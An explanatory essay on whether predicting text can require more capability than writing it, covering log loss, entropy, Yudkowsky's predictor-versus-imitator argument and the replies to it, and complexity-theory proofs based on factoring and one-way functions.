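# Why predicting text can demand more capability than producing it

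## Next-token prediction and how it is scored

A language model is a program that reads the start of a text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers make one by *pretraining* a neural network, which means running it over an enormous body of text written by other people and repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to what actually came next. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for predicting other people's writing, which can be harder than producing that writing was. A novelist knows from the outset who the murderer is, and a clerk can copy a river's height off a gauge without knowing anything about rivers. The model has only the earlier pages from which to predict the murderer's name or the clerk's next figure. The best-known statement of this argument is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The dispute over it concerns what a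 system must be able to do, and what kind of computation it must contain, to predict well, and much of the answer depends on how predictions are scored.

### Tokens and the chain rule

Models handle text in *tokens*, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* splits "three" into "th" and "ree". The *author* of a text is whoever or whatever produced it, such as a person, a program or a gauge wired to a printer. The *predictor* is the system that reads the start of the text and gives a probability to every possible next token.

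Predicting one token at a time may look like a petty task next to judging whole texts. Mathematically it is the same task. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a three-token text is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

where the upright bar means "given", and the pattern continues for a text of any length. A full set of next-token probabilities therefore fixes the probability of every possible text.

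Whole-text probabilities can also be converted back into next-token probabilities. The probability that a certain token comes next is the total probability of all texts that begin with the words so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the words so far. Nobody can compute these sums by brute force, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens. Cao and Vempala (2025) also note in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that producing whole documents and predicting next tokens are equivalent in terms of probabilities, but not when computing time is taken into account.

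When a model in pretraining predicts the four-hundredth token of a text, it reads the author's own 399 tokens, not its guesses at them. In *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, Tewari (2025) explains this method, which engineers call teacher forcing. A model that writes has only its own earlier output to continue from and can steer towards things it handles well, but in pretraining it has to predict whatever the author wrote next.

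### Log loss

At each token, the predictor incurs a penalty called the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual token. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat (about 1.44 bits) for natural logarithms.

Take the text "It rained today", and treat each word as one token. A predictor gives "It" a probability of 1/8 as the opening word, which costs 3 bits. After "It", it gives "rained" 1/32, for 5 bits. After "It rained", it gives "today" 1/2, for 1 bit. The total is 9 bits, or 3 bits per token. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 1/512 for the whole text, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/512 is again 9. So the sum of the token losses is just the log loss on the complete text. (Papers often report *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. Here it is 8, as if the predictor had been choosing among eight equally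 likely tokens each time.)

If the predictor had given "today" a probability of only 1/16, the loss on the last token would have been 4 bits. If it had given "today" no probability at all, the loss would have been infinite. The loss is zero when the predictor gives the right token a probability of 1. This scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily, and the average loss is lowest only when the predictor gives the true odds. Suppose the next token is "yes" three times in four and "no" otherwise. A predictor that gives those odds averages 0.81 bits. One that splits its probability evenly averages 1 bit, and one that gives "yes" 99 percent averages 1.67 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits whenever the token is "no".

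### Entropy and divergence

The 0.81 bits in that example are a floor, and every loss has one. Write p for the true distribution of texts, the one that the author's habits and circumstances produce, and q for the predictor's. For any single text x,

−log q(x) = −log p(x) + log [p(x) / q(x)]

since the two log p(x) terms cancel. Now average both sides over the texts that the author actually produces:

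expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Cao and Vempala prove this as a short lemma for whole documents, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the figure per token. H(p) is the *entropy* of the text, the average loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. It does not depend on q, so training cannot lower it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler *divergence* of the predicted distribution from the true one, and training can lower the loss only by shrinking this term. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. In the example above, the even split has a divergence of 0.19 bits and the overconfident forecast has one of 0.86 bits.

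Entropy includes uncertainty about anything the author knows that has left no trace in the text so far, and even the ideal predictor cannot reduce it. But if the text so far settles the answer, the entropy is zero, however much work it takes to find the answer. Suppose a page gives two large numbers and then their product, and the author multiplies correctly. A predictor that cannot multiply, and gives each digit of the product one chance in ten, loses 3.3 bits per digit. All of that loss is divergence, because the two numbers already determine the product.

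A training run measures only the sum of the text's entropy and the loss that a better predictor could remove. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing exactly, so the measured loss does not show how much room for improvement is left. Researchers fit curves to estimate the part that no predictor could remove, which they call the irreducible loss.

### Three different tasks

People use "generating text" for tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. The easiest is to write one acceptable text. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a pure form of this task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). An adversary lists, one by one, the strings of an unknown language drawn from a possibly infinite list of candidates, and an agent must reach a point after which everything it produces is new and belongs to the language. They proved that some agent succeeds for every countable list of candidates,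 even though older results by Gold and Angluin show that identifying the language is often impossible. However, *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) points out that their agent may keep to smaller and smaller parts of the language, until it covers a vanishing fraction of it. The agent would still produce acceptable text, but it would be very bad at predicting other people's sentences because it would give nearly all of them zero probability.

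*Sampling* requires more, because the texts must also appear with the right frequencies, but it doesn't require stating what those frequencies are. Assigning the right probability to a text that somebody else wrote is a separate task. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) notes that this task and sampling are not computationally equivalent in general.

The distinction between sampling from a distribution and computing its probabilities goes back to work by Michael Kearns and colleagues in 1994, which Tewari reviews. They studied circuits whose input bits are coin flips and whose output bits are each 1 if at least one of a few chosen inputs is 1. Sampling from such a circuit is easy, because one only has to flip the coins and read the output. Computing the probability of a given output in effect requires counting the input settings that produce it, and Kearns and colleagues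 showed that no efficient evaluator exists for these circuits in general, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Moni Naor later constructed an opposite case, in which anyone can compute the probability of a given string but producing a new one seems to require a secret key.

So evaluating is not always harder than sampling, but a good next-token predictor must be able to do both. Multiplying its probabilities for each token gives the probability of any text, and drawing tokens from them one at a time gives a sample. An author doesn't need to be able to evaluate the probability of a text, and often doesn't need anything like the ability to sample.

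### Two loaded coins

A small example shows what the predictor has to do that the author does not. Suppose an author has two loaded coins in a bag. Coin A lands heads 80 percent of the time and coin B 20 percent. The author pulls one out without looking, tosses it ten times and writes down the results. The author can do this without knowing that the coins are loaded or by how much.

The predictor sees only the results so far. Assume that it has learned from many earlier texts how the author works, so that before the first toss it gives each coin a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, each head multiplies the odds on coin A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.8 times the current probability of coin A plus 0.2 times that of coin B. Here is a run in which the author happened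 to draw coin A:

| Toss | Probability of coin A before the toss | Predicted probability of heads | Result | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | heads | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.680 | heads | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.765 | tails | 2.087 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | heads | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.765 | heads | 0.387 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.791 | heads | 0.339 |
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.798 | tails | 2.305 |
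| 8 | 0.985 | 0.791 | heads | 0.339 |
| 9 | 0.996 | 0.798 | heads | 0.326 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.799 | heads | 0.323 |

The losses add up to 8.22 bits. Somebody who had seen the author draw coin A would have given heads a probability of 0.8 on every toss and lost 7.22 bits on the same run. The difference is almost exactly one bit, which is the information gained by learning which coin was drawn. Most of this extra loss falls on the first few tosses. It would still be about one bit over a thousand tosses, so an inference can account for a tiny share of the total loss even when every later prediction depends on it.

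Averaged over all possible runs, the Bayesian predictor's loss is 8.15 bits per ten tosses. This equals the entropy of the text, so no predictor can have a lower average loss. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of one half, whatever the evidence, has an average loss of 10 bits. The extra 1.85 bits are the divergence of its predictions from the true distribution.

A predictor that copies the author's method picks a coin at random, then gives that coin's odds for all ten tosses. This produces runs with exactly the right frequencies, but it predicts the author's run badly. Half the time it picks the wrong coin, and its loss then averages 19.2 bits. This brings its overall average to 13.2 bits, well above that of the predictor that ignores the evidence.

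The inference in this example is very easy. The probabilities depend only on the number of heads minus tails so far, so a lookup table with nineteen entries could replace the Bayes' rule calculation at the moment of prediction. The example shows that prediction can include a step that the author skipped. Whether that step is hard, and whether it requires anything like search or planning, depends on what replaces the coin.

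### Base models and the models people use

A *base model* is a model that has only been through pretraining. The models people use in 2026 have had further training, and Tewari describes the usual stages. Developers first use instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check that the answer is correct, which developers use heavily for mathematics and programming.

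In pretraining, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the tokens the author wrote, so a correct proof that differs from the author's earns no credit. In reinforcement learning with an automatic check, any proof that passes gets full marks, even if nobody has written it before. After this training, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token, so in a narrow sense it is still a next-token predictor, but those probabilities are no longer estimates of what somebody else will write.

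The most spectacular results are therefore weak evidence about prediction on its own. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to coverage collected by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, it also took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance. Claude is not a base model. Pretraining presumably supplied much of the mathematics that the later stages built on, but nobody knows how much of the result to credit to it, and Tewari notes that there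 is little theory of what each stage of training contributes. To find out what prediction alone demands, researchers have to study base models or train small models only on prediction.

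## The argument and the dispute over what it shows

Yudkowsky wrote his post to rebut a common inference: language models only learn to imitate human writing, so training gives them no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack. Experts drew this inference too. One commenter had heard skilled Google engineers say that even enormous networks must top out at human level, because the internet itself is human-level. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied on April 8, less than a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the author whose next word it predicts. The argument has three premises:

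1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to what an author actually wrote. Writing something plausible earns nothing.
2. What the author wrote often depends on things that the text so far does not state.
3. Working those things out can take more ability than the author needed to write the text.

Yudkowsky draws three conclusions, which stand on very different footings:

- (a) Training goes on rewarding improvement after a model has reached human level.
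- (b) The task is harder than being a human.
- (c) A system that learns the task will probably not think the way humans do.

### What the author has and the predictor lacks

In some of the examples, the author knows or chooses something that the predictor cannot see yet. Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its author can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A predictor that has read only "8,633" has to factor it to predict 89, and can then find 97 by division. If the primes have several hundred digits each, anyone with a computer can still produce the line, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the primes from their product.

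Yudkowsky makes the same point with a hash followed by its plaintext. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The author computes the hash from the plaintext but writes the hash first.

In both cases, the text reverses the order in which the author made things. Tom Shlomi, a commenter, generalized this. If texts always gave causes before effects, he argued, a predictor could not become better than the process that produced them, but texts often give the outcome first. But order matters less than what the text leaves out. In the example of the two loaded coins, the tosses appear in the right order, and the predictor still has to infer which coin the author drew.

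Yudkowsky contrasts pretraining with the training of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could fool the second with hash pairs it made up, because it could choose the plaintext first and then compute the hash, as the author does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, objected that a GAN which has to continue somebody else's text faces an even harder task than a predictor. Given a stranger's hash, it too would have to find the plaintext, and it would have to commit to one answer, whereas a predictor can assign probabilities to several. So the author's advantage here comes from controlling the whole text, including the beginning.

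If somebody asks you for random words, you can say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything you ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a 20 percent chance, for a loss of 2.3 bits on that word. But the earlier words and posts may not determine the next word in the way that the product of two primes determines its factors. If even an ideal predictor could only narrow the word down to a million equally likely candidates, the average loss could not fall below about 20 bits, however intelligent the predictor was.

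People also make mistakes, usually without knowing it. Yudkowsky points out that a model is trained to predict which mistakes a person will make, and he compares a model that can do this to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

The best-known example of private knowledge comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, at the company's GTC conference in March 2023. They recorded it the day after GPT-4's launch, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). Sutskever used the example to explain why predicting the next word more accurately means understanding the text better. Suppose a detective novel has a complicated plot, many characters and events, and clues whose meaning is unclear. On the last page, the detective, who has collected all the clues, gathers everybody and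 says he will reveal who committed the crime. He begins, "That person's name is", and the model has to predict the name that follows.

In the same conversation, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world". He argued that a network that compresses the statistics of text very well learns some representation of the process that produced the text. Yudkowsky credits him with a similar remark, that text is the shadow of the causal processes behind it.

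If a predictor considers six suspects equally likely, its loss on the culprit's name is about 2.6 bits, and solving the case would reduce that to nearly zero. The novelist chose the culprit and planted the clues, so never had to solve the case. However, a predictor could also reduce its loss somewhat just by knowing that in this genre the first person the police arrest is rarely guilty. A better guess at the name therefore doesn't prove that the predictor worked out the answer from the clues.

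The author also has more time. People write much of the internet's text over hours or days, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky puts loosely at 200. A person may take an hour to write a rap battle, but a model has to anticipate the lines on the fly to achieve the lowest loss. Readers pointed out that people do improvise rap battles. The model gets some help from reading the author's finished lines before it predicts the next one, but it cannot draft and revise a line before assigning a probability.

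Finally, some authors only report what happened. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, which they might not have needed to run if they could have predicted the results. Journalists write up the day's events, which perhaps nobody was intelligent enough to foresee. In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Reeves (2026) gives a newer example, crediting Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who know nothing about a new disease write down case histories, such as that of a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a model has to predict it, and Reeves argues that increasingly accurate predictions will at some point require a theory of the disease.

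That seems right, but the example compares the model only with a doctor who is taking notes. An epidemiologist who studied the same thousand case histories might find the same pattern, so the example doesn't show that the model needs abilities beyond those of the best human analyst.

Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (2022) had already reached the first of Yudkowsky's conclusions with a simpler argument. A model that perfectly predicted internet text would have to model everything that shaped the text, which includes much more than the people who typed it. Suppose the text includes many games that the chess program Stockfish played against itself. A model with superhuman chess ability would predict those games better than one without it, even if a person typed in every move. Nardo suggests thinking of the internet as written by the entire universe, with humans as the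 parts that touch the keyboard. The argument requires only that some text come from a source more capable than people. It would hold even if prediction were no harder than production, because the model only has to match Stockfish.

### Whether training rewards improvement past human level

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts this conclusion, which follows from the mathematics of log loss. When the preceding text determines something that people cannot work out, a predictor with human abilities has a divergence above zero, and a better predictor would have a lower loss. One such case refutes the claim that human text limits predictors to human ability. Even a reviewer who expects language models to be a dead end called the point valid.

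A commenter called titotal objected that a model trained on every chess game humans have played, but no games by computers, would only learn to play human chess, however good it became. Its training would be devoted to modeling the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it. Shlomi replied that if the game records name the winner before the moves, one could get superhuman play by starting a new record that says White wins.

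Bayes' rule suggests a much smaller gain. The probability of a move given that White wins is its ordinary probability multiplied by White's chance of winning after that move and divided by White's average chance of winning from the position. Suppose strong players find a brilliant move in one game out of a hundred, and it gives them a 90 percent chance of winning where the average is 45 percent. A perfect predictor told that White will win gives the move a probability of 2 percent. This requires estimating accurately how good the move is, so training rewards that ability. But the games the predictor produces would still look like games that humans won, and titotal is right about those.

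Another worry is that the system may be unable to earn the reward. Christiano imagined a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Playing perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in a sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a system trained on this game wins a third of the time, it has learned nothing remarkable, and you can't infer anything interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

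In this game, a system that becomes slightly better at codebreaking still wins a third of its games, so training can't reinforce the improvement. The factoring and hash examples have the same weakness. They establish that prediction can demand more than human ability, but they are poor evidence that training would ever give a model that ability. Results sections, news stories and case histories are better evidence, because a slightly better model of the world should have a slightly lower loss on them. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defended Yudkowsky in roughly these terms, saying that the argument concerns which way the loss slopes for a model of about human ability, not the lowest loss anyone could reach.

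### Whether the task is harder than being a human

Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a long reply the next day, though he agreed that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human level. He argued that brains also predict what their senses will report, and that this task has no ceiling either. His example was a friend who had worked on the Large Hadron Collider data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a brain that could predict the combined results of an enormous number of particle collisions. With unlimited computation, Kulveit argued, predicting the senses and predicting the internet both amount to understanding everything in the universe that can be understood. In his account, people and language models differ in the data they predict, their design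 and the computation available to them.

Yudkowsky answered that the sentence meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the model's task. This still looked like a type error to Kulveit, who argued in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that two tasks can be compared only once each has a performance threshold. Predicting the signals from your retina well enough to live as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly. But at the levels that people and models actually reach, neither task is the harder one, because a person cannot predict text as well as GPT-4 did and GPT-4 could not do everything a person does. Nobody concludes that a phone is more intelligent than its owner just because it can store a random number of 50,000 digits and the owner cannot.

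Another reply in the thread was an offer of a million dollars to any reader who could prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Anyone who tried faced a very hard task with a high reward, but became no smarter. A commenter joked that predicting their own senses during those five minutes had gone rather well in a quiet room, and even better with their eyes closed. People can make their surroundings easier to predict, whereas a model in pretraining has to predict whatever text it is given.

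Christiano thought the comparison could even be reversed. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, and near-perfect fitness is probably harder to achieve than near-perfect log loss. GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier to achieve than human performance at human tasks.

In a later review of the post, one reviewer proposed a modest reading, which Yudkowsky affirmed, that the task leaves room to do better than a human would. The same reviewer added that this holds for practically all tasks, including chess and computing the digits of pi. Read this way, the claim is true, but it repeats the no-ceiling claim and isn't specific to text. Another reviewer accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The accusation seems fair for this sentence, because "harder than being an actual human" sounds like a ranking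 of two tasks, and none of the examples supports a ranking.

### Whether the model will think unlike a human

Yudkowsky goes on to argue that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, since their task is different from being a human and harder. The reviewer who made the motte-and-bailey charge noticed that the difficulty adds little to this argument, because if anything makes a model think differently, it is that the task is different.

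Kulveit argued that limits on computation could make a model either more or less like a human. If somebody makes the same kind of mistake systematically, the way to predict it that takes the least computation is often to run the same faulty procedure, which would make the model more like a human. If the mistakes are random, predicting them is like predicting lottery numbers, and a model with limited resources would do better not to try. He applied the same reasoning to "mongo". He said that a mind that could give the word a 20 percent chance would be well beyond superintelligence and belongs in philosophical thought experiments, and that imagining such a mind is a bad way to understand GPT-4.

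Christiano expected models to think very unlike humans in the limit, but he thought the period before the limit mattered more. He considered it an open question whether a model in that period does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting what a person would say. He suggested comparing two forecasts of how a news story turns out. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability consists of human reasoning steps that it has learned to copy, and those steps work for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano believed that each method was better in some ways.

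Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has a more general reason to doubt that a system's training task shows how it thinks. Neuroscientists increasingly believe that brains also learn by predicting their next sensations, yet a person doing arithmetic just carries the one and has no sense of predicting anything. Alexander cites work at Anthropic which found that Claude predicts where a line of text will break by tracking its position along the line with helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. No person would recognize this as thinking, but he also cites a study in which brain cells that track location use doughnut-shaped structures in high-dimensional spaces. The low-level mechanisms are strange in both cases, which leaves open whether the reasoning built on them is similar.

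### Predictors and simulators

The post ends with the line "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors." The word "simulator" comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares a trained model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. The model can continue the words of a genius or a fool without being either, just as the same physics can govern a person or a rock. Janus also rejected the idea of a human ceiling, writing that the most capable author in a dataset does not set the upper bound on what a system can learn from it.

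Yudkowsky objects to the idea that a model has a powerful general ability to be anybody, and a lesser part that works out whom to be. In the "mongo" example, most of the work is identifying exactly who is talking. Similarly, a person who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does not do it by being like a handaxe. Christiano agreed that first choosing whom to simulate and then simulating them is probably a bad description of what GPT does.

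Janus replied that a predictor with a sampling loop *is* a simulator. Nardo drew a distinction that resolves most of the disagreement. "GPT" can mean the function that predicts, which takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token, or the process that simulates by repeatedly running the function, drawing a token and adding it to the text.

But a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* described a case where thinking of the model as a simulator leads to the wrong expectation about its output. Suppose a model trains on many hashes, each followed by its plaintext, and can compute a hash but cannot reverse one. A simulation of the author would secretly pick a phrase, print its hash and then print the phrase, so that every pair matched. Training selects against this because the hashes in the training data come from other people's phrases, so a model that expects the hash of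 its own secret phrase is nearly always wrong. It does best by giving each of the sixteen possible characters the same probability, for a loss of 4 bits per character, and then predicting some ordinary phrase. Text drawn from this model therefore consists of random hashes followed by phrases that don't match them, a mistake no author with a hashing program would make. So when computation is limited, the best available predictor can be a worse writer than the people it learned from. Another commenter replied that if the phrases are predictable enough, the model can hash the likely ones and improve its predictions a little.

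### Whether the question is now academic

The reviewer who made the motte-and-bailey charge also thought the debate was losing relevance. Developers had begun to use synthetic data, human feedback and other methods, so the question of what a model could learn purely from predicting human text was "academic in 2024". The question has become more academic since then. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, stresses that reinforcement learning takes a model beyond existing text, and no argument about human authors can establish a limit on how far it goes.

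The remark is fair as a point about how capable the finished systems can become, but it doesn't settle what a model learns from prediction itself. The argument also keeps returning because people still call these systems mere next-token predictors. *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, links back to Yudkowsky's post. Reeves, who had long shared the confusion himself, wrote out his version of the argument in July so that he could link to it whenever the confusion came up. He claims only that there is no clear ceiling.

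## Proofs that text easy to write can be infeasible to predict

In Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their prime factors, the author only has to multiply, but the predictor has to factor. Complexity theorists have turned this example into a family of theorems about texts that a short program can write quickly. The theorems show that, for each of these texts, any fast predictor whose loss came close to the text's entropy would also solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being infeasible.

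"Fast" here means running in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length, such as its square or cube. A predictor with this limit is a *bounded predictor*. The theorems cover every bounded predictor, whatever its design or training, including any built by hand with full knowledge of how the program works.

### Factoring

A program can quickly draw two random n-bit primes, p and q, multiply them to get N, and print N, p and q in that order. To find each prime, it draws random n-bit numbers and checks each with a fast primality test until it finds a prime.

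Now suppose somebody owns a bounded predictor that gives the correct probabilities for every next digit of this program's output. A stranger hands over a number N, which is the product of two random n-bit primes. The owner can factor it in three steps:

1. Give the predictor N as the start of a text.
2. Draw a digit from the probabilities it returns, and add that digit to the text.
3. Repeat until the text contains two more numbers.

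After N, the program can only print p and then q, or q and then p. A predictor with the correct probabilities assigns zero to anything else, so the digits drawn from it always give the two factors. The owner consults the predictor once per digit, so the procedure runs in polynomial time. But nobody knows a polynomial-time way to factor such products. The predictor cannot exist if, as Cao and Vempala assume, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on at least 99 percent of them once the primes are long enough. Their paper includes a short version of this proof.

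The argument also works for approximate predictors. If a predictor's average loss exceeds the entropy by d bits, the digits drawn from it spell out the factors with a probability of at least 1/2ᵈ. To see why, suppose the program always prints the smaller prime first, so that only one continuation is correct. The chance of drawing it is the probability Q that the predictor gives it, and the loss on it is −log₂ Q. If the loss is always d bits, Q is always 1/2ᵈ. If the loss varies around an average of d, the average of Q is higher than that, because lowering the loss by one bit doubles Q while raising it by one bit only halves Q. A predictor within 10 bits of the entropy would therefore factor at least one product in 1,024 on average, and the successes could be identified by multiplying the drawn factors.

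*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) traces the factoring argument to a May 2023 blog post and extends it well beyond factoring.

### The cost for 512-bit primes

Suppose each prime has 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits. About one number in 355 of this size is prime, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵¹ primes to choose from, and each choice carries about 502.5 bits of information. The ordered pair carries about 1,005 bits. This is also the entropy of the whole text, whatever the order of the three numbers, because p and q determine N.

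If the program prints p, q, N, a bounded predictor can reach that figure almost exactly. It gives each bit of a prime nearly even odds until only the last twenty bits remain. Then it tests which of the about one million remaining candidates are prime and uses those to predict the last bits. If primes are scattered as randomly as they appear to be, this loses less than a thousandth of a bit. The predictor then multiplies the two primes to predict N with no loss.

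In the order N, p, q, one might expect a predictor that cannot factor to lose about 500 extra bits, which is nearly all the information in p. (It gets q by division.) But factoring becomes easy partway through p. In 1996, the cryptographer Don Coppersmith published a polynomial-time method for factoring N once the top half of the bits of p is known. A predictor that uses this method only has to guess its way through the first 256 bits of p, and can compute the rest. These are the approximate average losses in bits:

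| Order and predictor | N | p | q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, N: can multiply | 0 | 502.5 | 502.5 | 1,005 |
| N, p, q: unlimited computation | 1,004 | 1 | 0 | 1,005 |
| N, p, q: can divide and use Coppersmith's method | 1,019 | 254 | 0 | 1,273 |
| N, p, q: can divide | 1,019 | 502 | 0 | 1,521 |

The ideal predictor loses one bit on p because either factor could come first. The predictor that uses Coppersmith's method loses about 254 bits on p. It also loses about 15 extra bits on N, since no known fast test distinguishes a product of two large primes from other numbers without small factors. Its total penalty is roughly 270 bits, nearly all on the first half of p.

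On such text, log loss would reward a predictor for learning useful mathematics. Division saves about 502 bits per line, and Coppersmith's method saves 248 more. Only saving the last 270 bits or so requires something that nobody can do in polynomial time.

These totals assume the best methods anyone has published, and a better method might exist. The penalty that the proof guarantees is much smaller.

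### One-way functions

Multiplying two primes is a standard candidate for a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Formally, an algorithm receives only f(x), for a random n-bit input x, and succeeds if it finds any input with that output. The function is one-way if, for every polynomial-time algorithm and every constant c, the success rate falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough. Designers of cryptographic hash functions aim for this property.

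Arnon and colleagues extended the factoring argument to every one-way function whose outputs are as long as its inputs. A program can generate their text, (f(X), X), by drawing x at random and printing f(x) followed by x. They proved that any polynomial-time program that generates this text one token at a time, using only the preceding text, must diverge from the true distribution by more than log₂ n bits. As with factoring, a program with a smaller divergence could take f(x) for an unknown x and find an input that produces it with probability at least 1/n, which is too high for a one-way function.

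For n = 1,024, the guaranteed penalty is only 10 bits, compared with an entropy of 1,024 bits. Under the stronger assumption that no efficient algorithm can invert f with a success rate of even 1 in 2²⁰⁰, the same steps would give a penalty of more than 200 bits. But a penalty that large can't be guaranteed for all one-way functions, because a function can copy most of its input to its output, scramble the small remainder and still be one-way.

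A next-token predictor has to state probabilities as well as continue a text, and sometimes stating the probabilities makes the task infeasible. In 1994, Kearns and colleagues ruled out an efficient evaluator for the coin-flip circuits they studied, and an efficient predictor for those circuits would also be such an evaluator.

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes the general distinction as sampleable versus computable distributions. A distribution is *sampleable* if an efficient program can draw texts from it. It is *computable* if an efficient program can also add up the probabilities of all the texts that come before a given text in alphabetical order. Fortnow proves that these sums can be computed efficiently exactly when the next-token probabilities can. Efficient next-token predictors can therefore represent only computable distributions, which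 excludes (f(X), X) because it is sampleable but not computable.

In 2021, Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues had already found limits of this kind in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, for models that compute their next-token probabilities efficiently. Arnon and colleagues drop that condition. Their programs only have to draw the next token, not compute its probability, yet they still fail on (f(X), X), because it is infeasible to continue correctly from f(x) without knowing x.

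### The lowest loss a bounded predictor can reach

The minimum loss for a computationally bounded predictor can be higher than the entropy. This minimum is called *next-bit pseudoentropy*, and its definition resembles a test for forgeries.

The next-bit pseudoentropy of an m-bit text is defined using a forger with unlimited computing power and a judge with limited computing power. The forger supplies a replacement for the bit at a random position. The judge sees the earlier bits, together with either the real bit or the forged one, and tries to tell which it is. The forger is undetectable if no such judge does noticeably better than chance. The pseudoentropy is the highest total entropy that any undetectable forger can achieve, where the total is the entropy of the forged bit given the earlier bits, averaged over all positions and multiplied by m. It is never lower than the true entropy,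 because the forger can always supply the real bit.

In the factoring text, for example, a forger can replace a bit in the first half of p with a fair coin toss. No known efficient test could detect the change, even though N and the earlier bits of p almost always determine the real bit.

In 2012, Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved that a text's next-bit pseudoentropy is the lowest average loss that bounded predictors can reach, apart from an error that can be made smaller than one over any fixed power of the length. This means we can study the limits of all such predictors by studying the text's pseudoentropy. Arnon and colleagues restate the theorem for programs that generate text token by token, and Mazor, Morgan and Pass restate it for predictors in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026).

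Half of the proof is short. A judge can use a predictor to detect forgeries by measuring its log loss. No predictor's average loss on the forged bits can be lower than their entropy, so a noticeably lower loss on the real bits would let the judge tell the two apart. If the forgeries are undetectable, the predictor's loss on the real bits therefore cannot be noticeably lower than the entropy of the forged bits. The other half, which takes more work, shows that an undetectable forger exists whenever every bounded predictor has a loss this high.

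For (f(X), X), Arnon and colleagues conclude that the next-bit pseudoentropy exceeds the true entropy by at least half of log₂ n.

### Text that looks like noise

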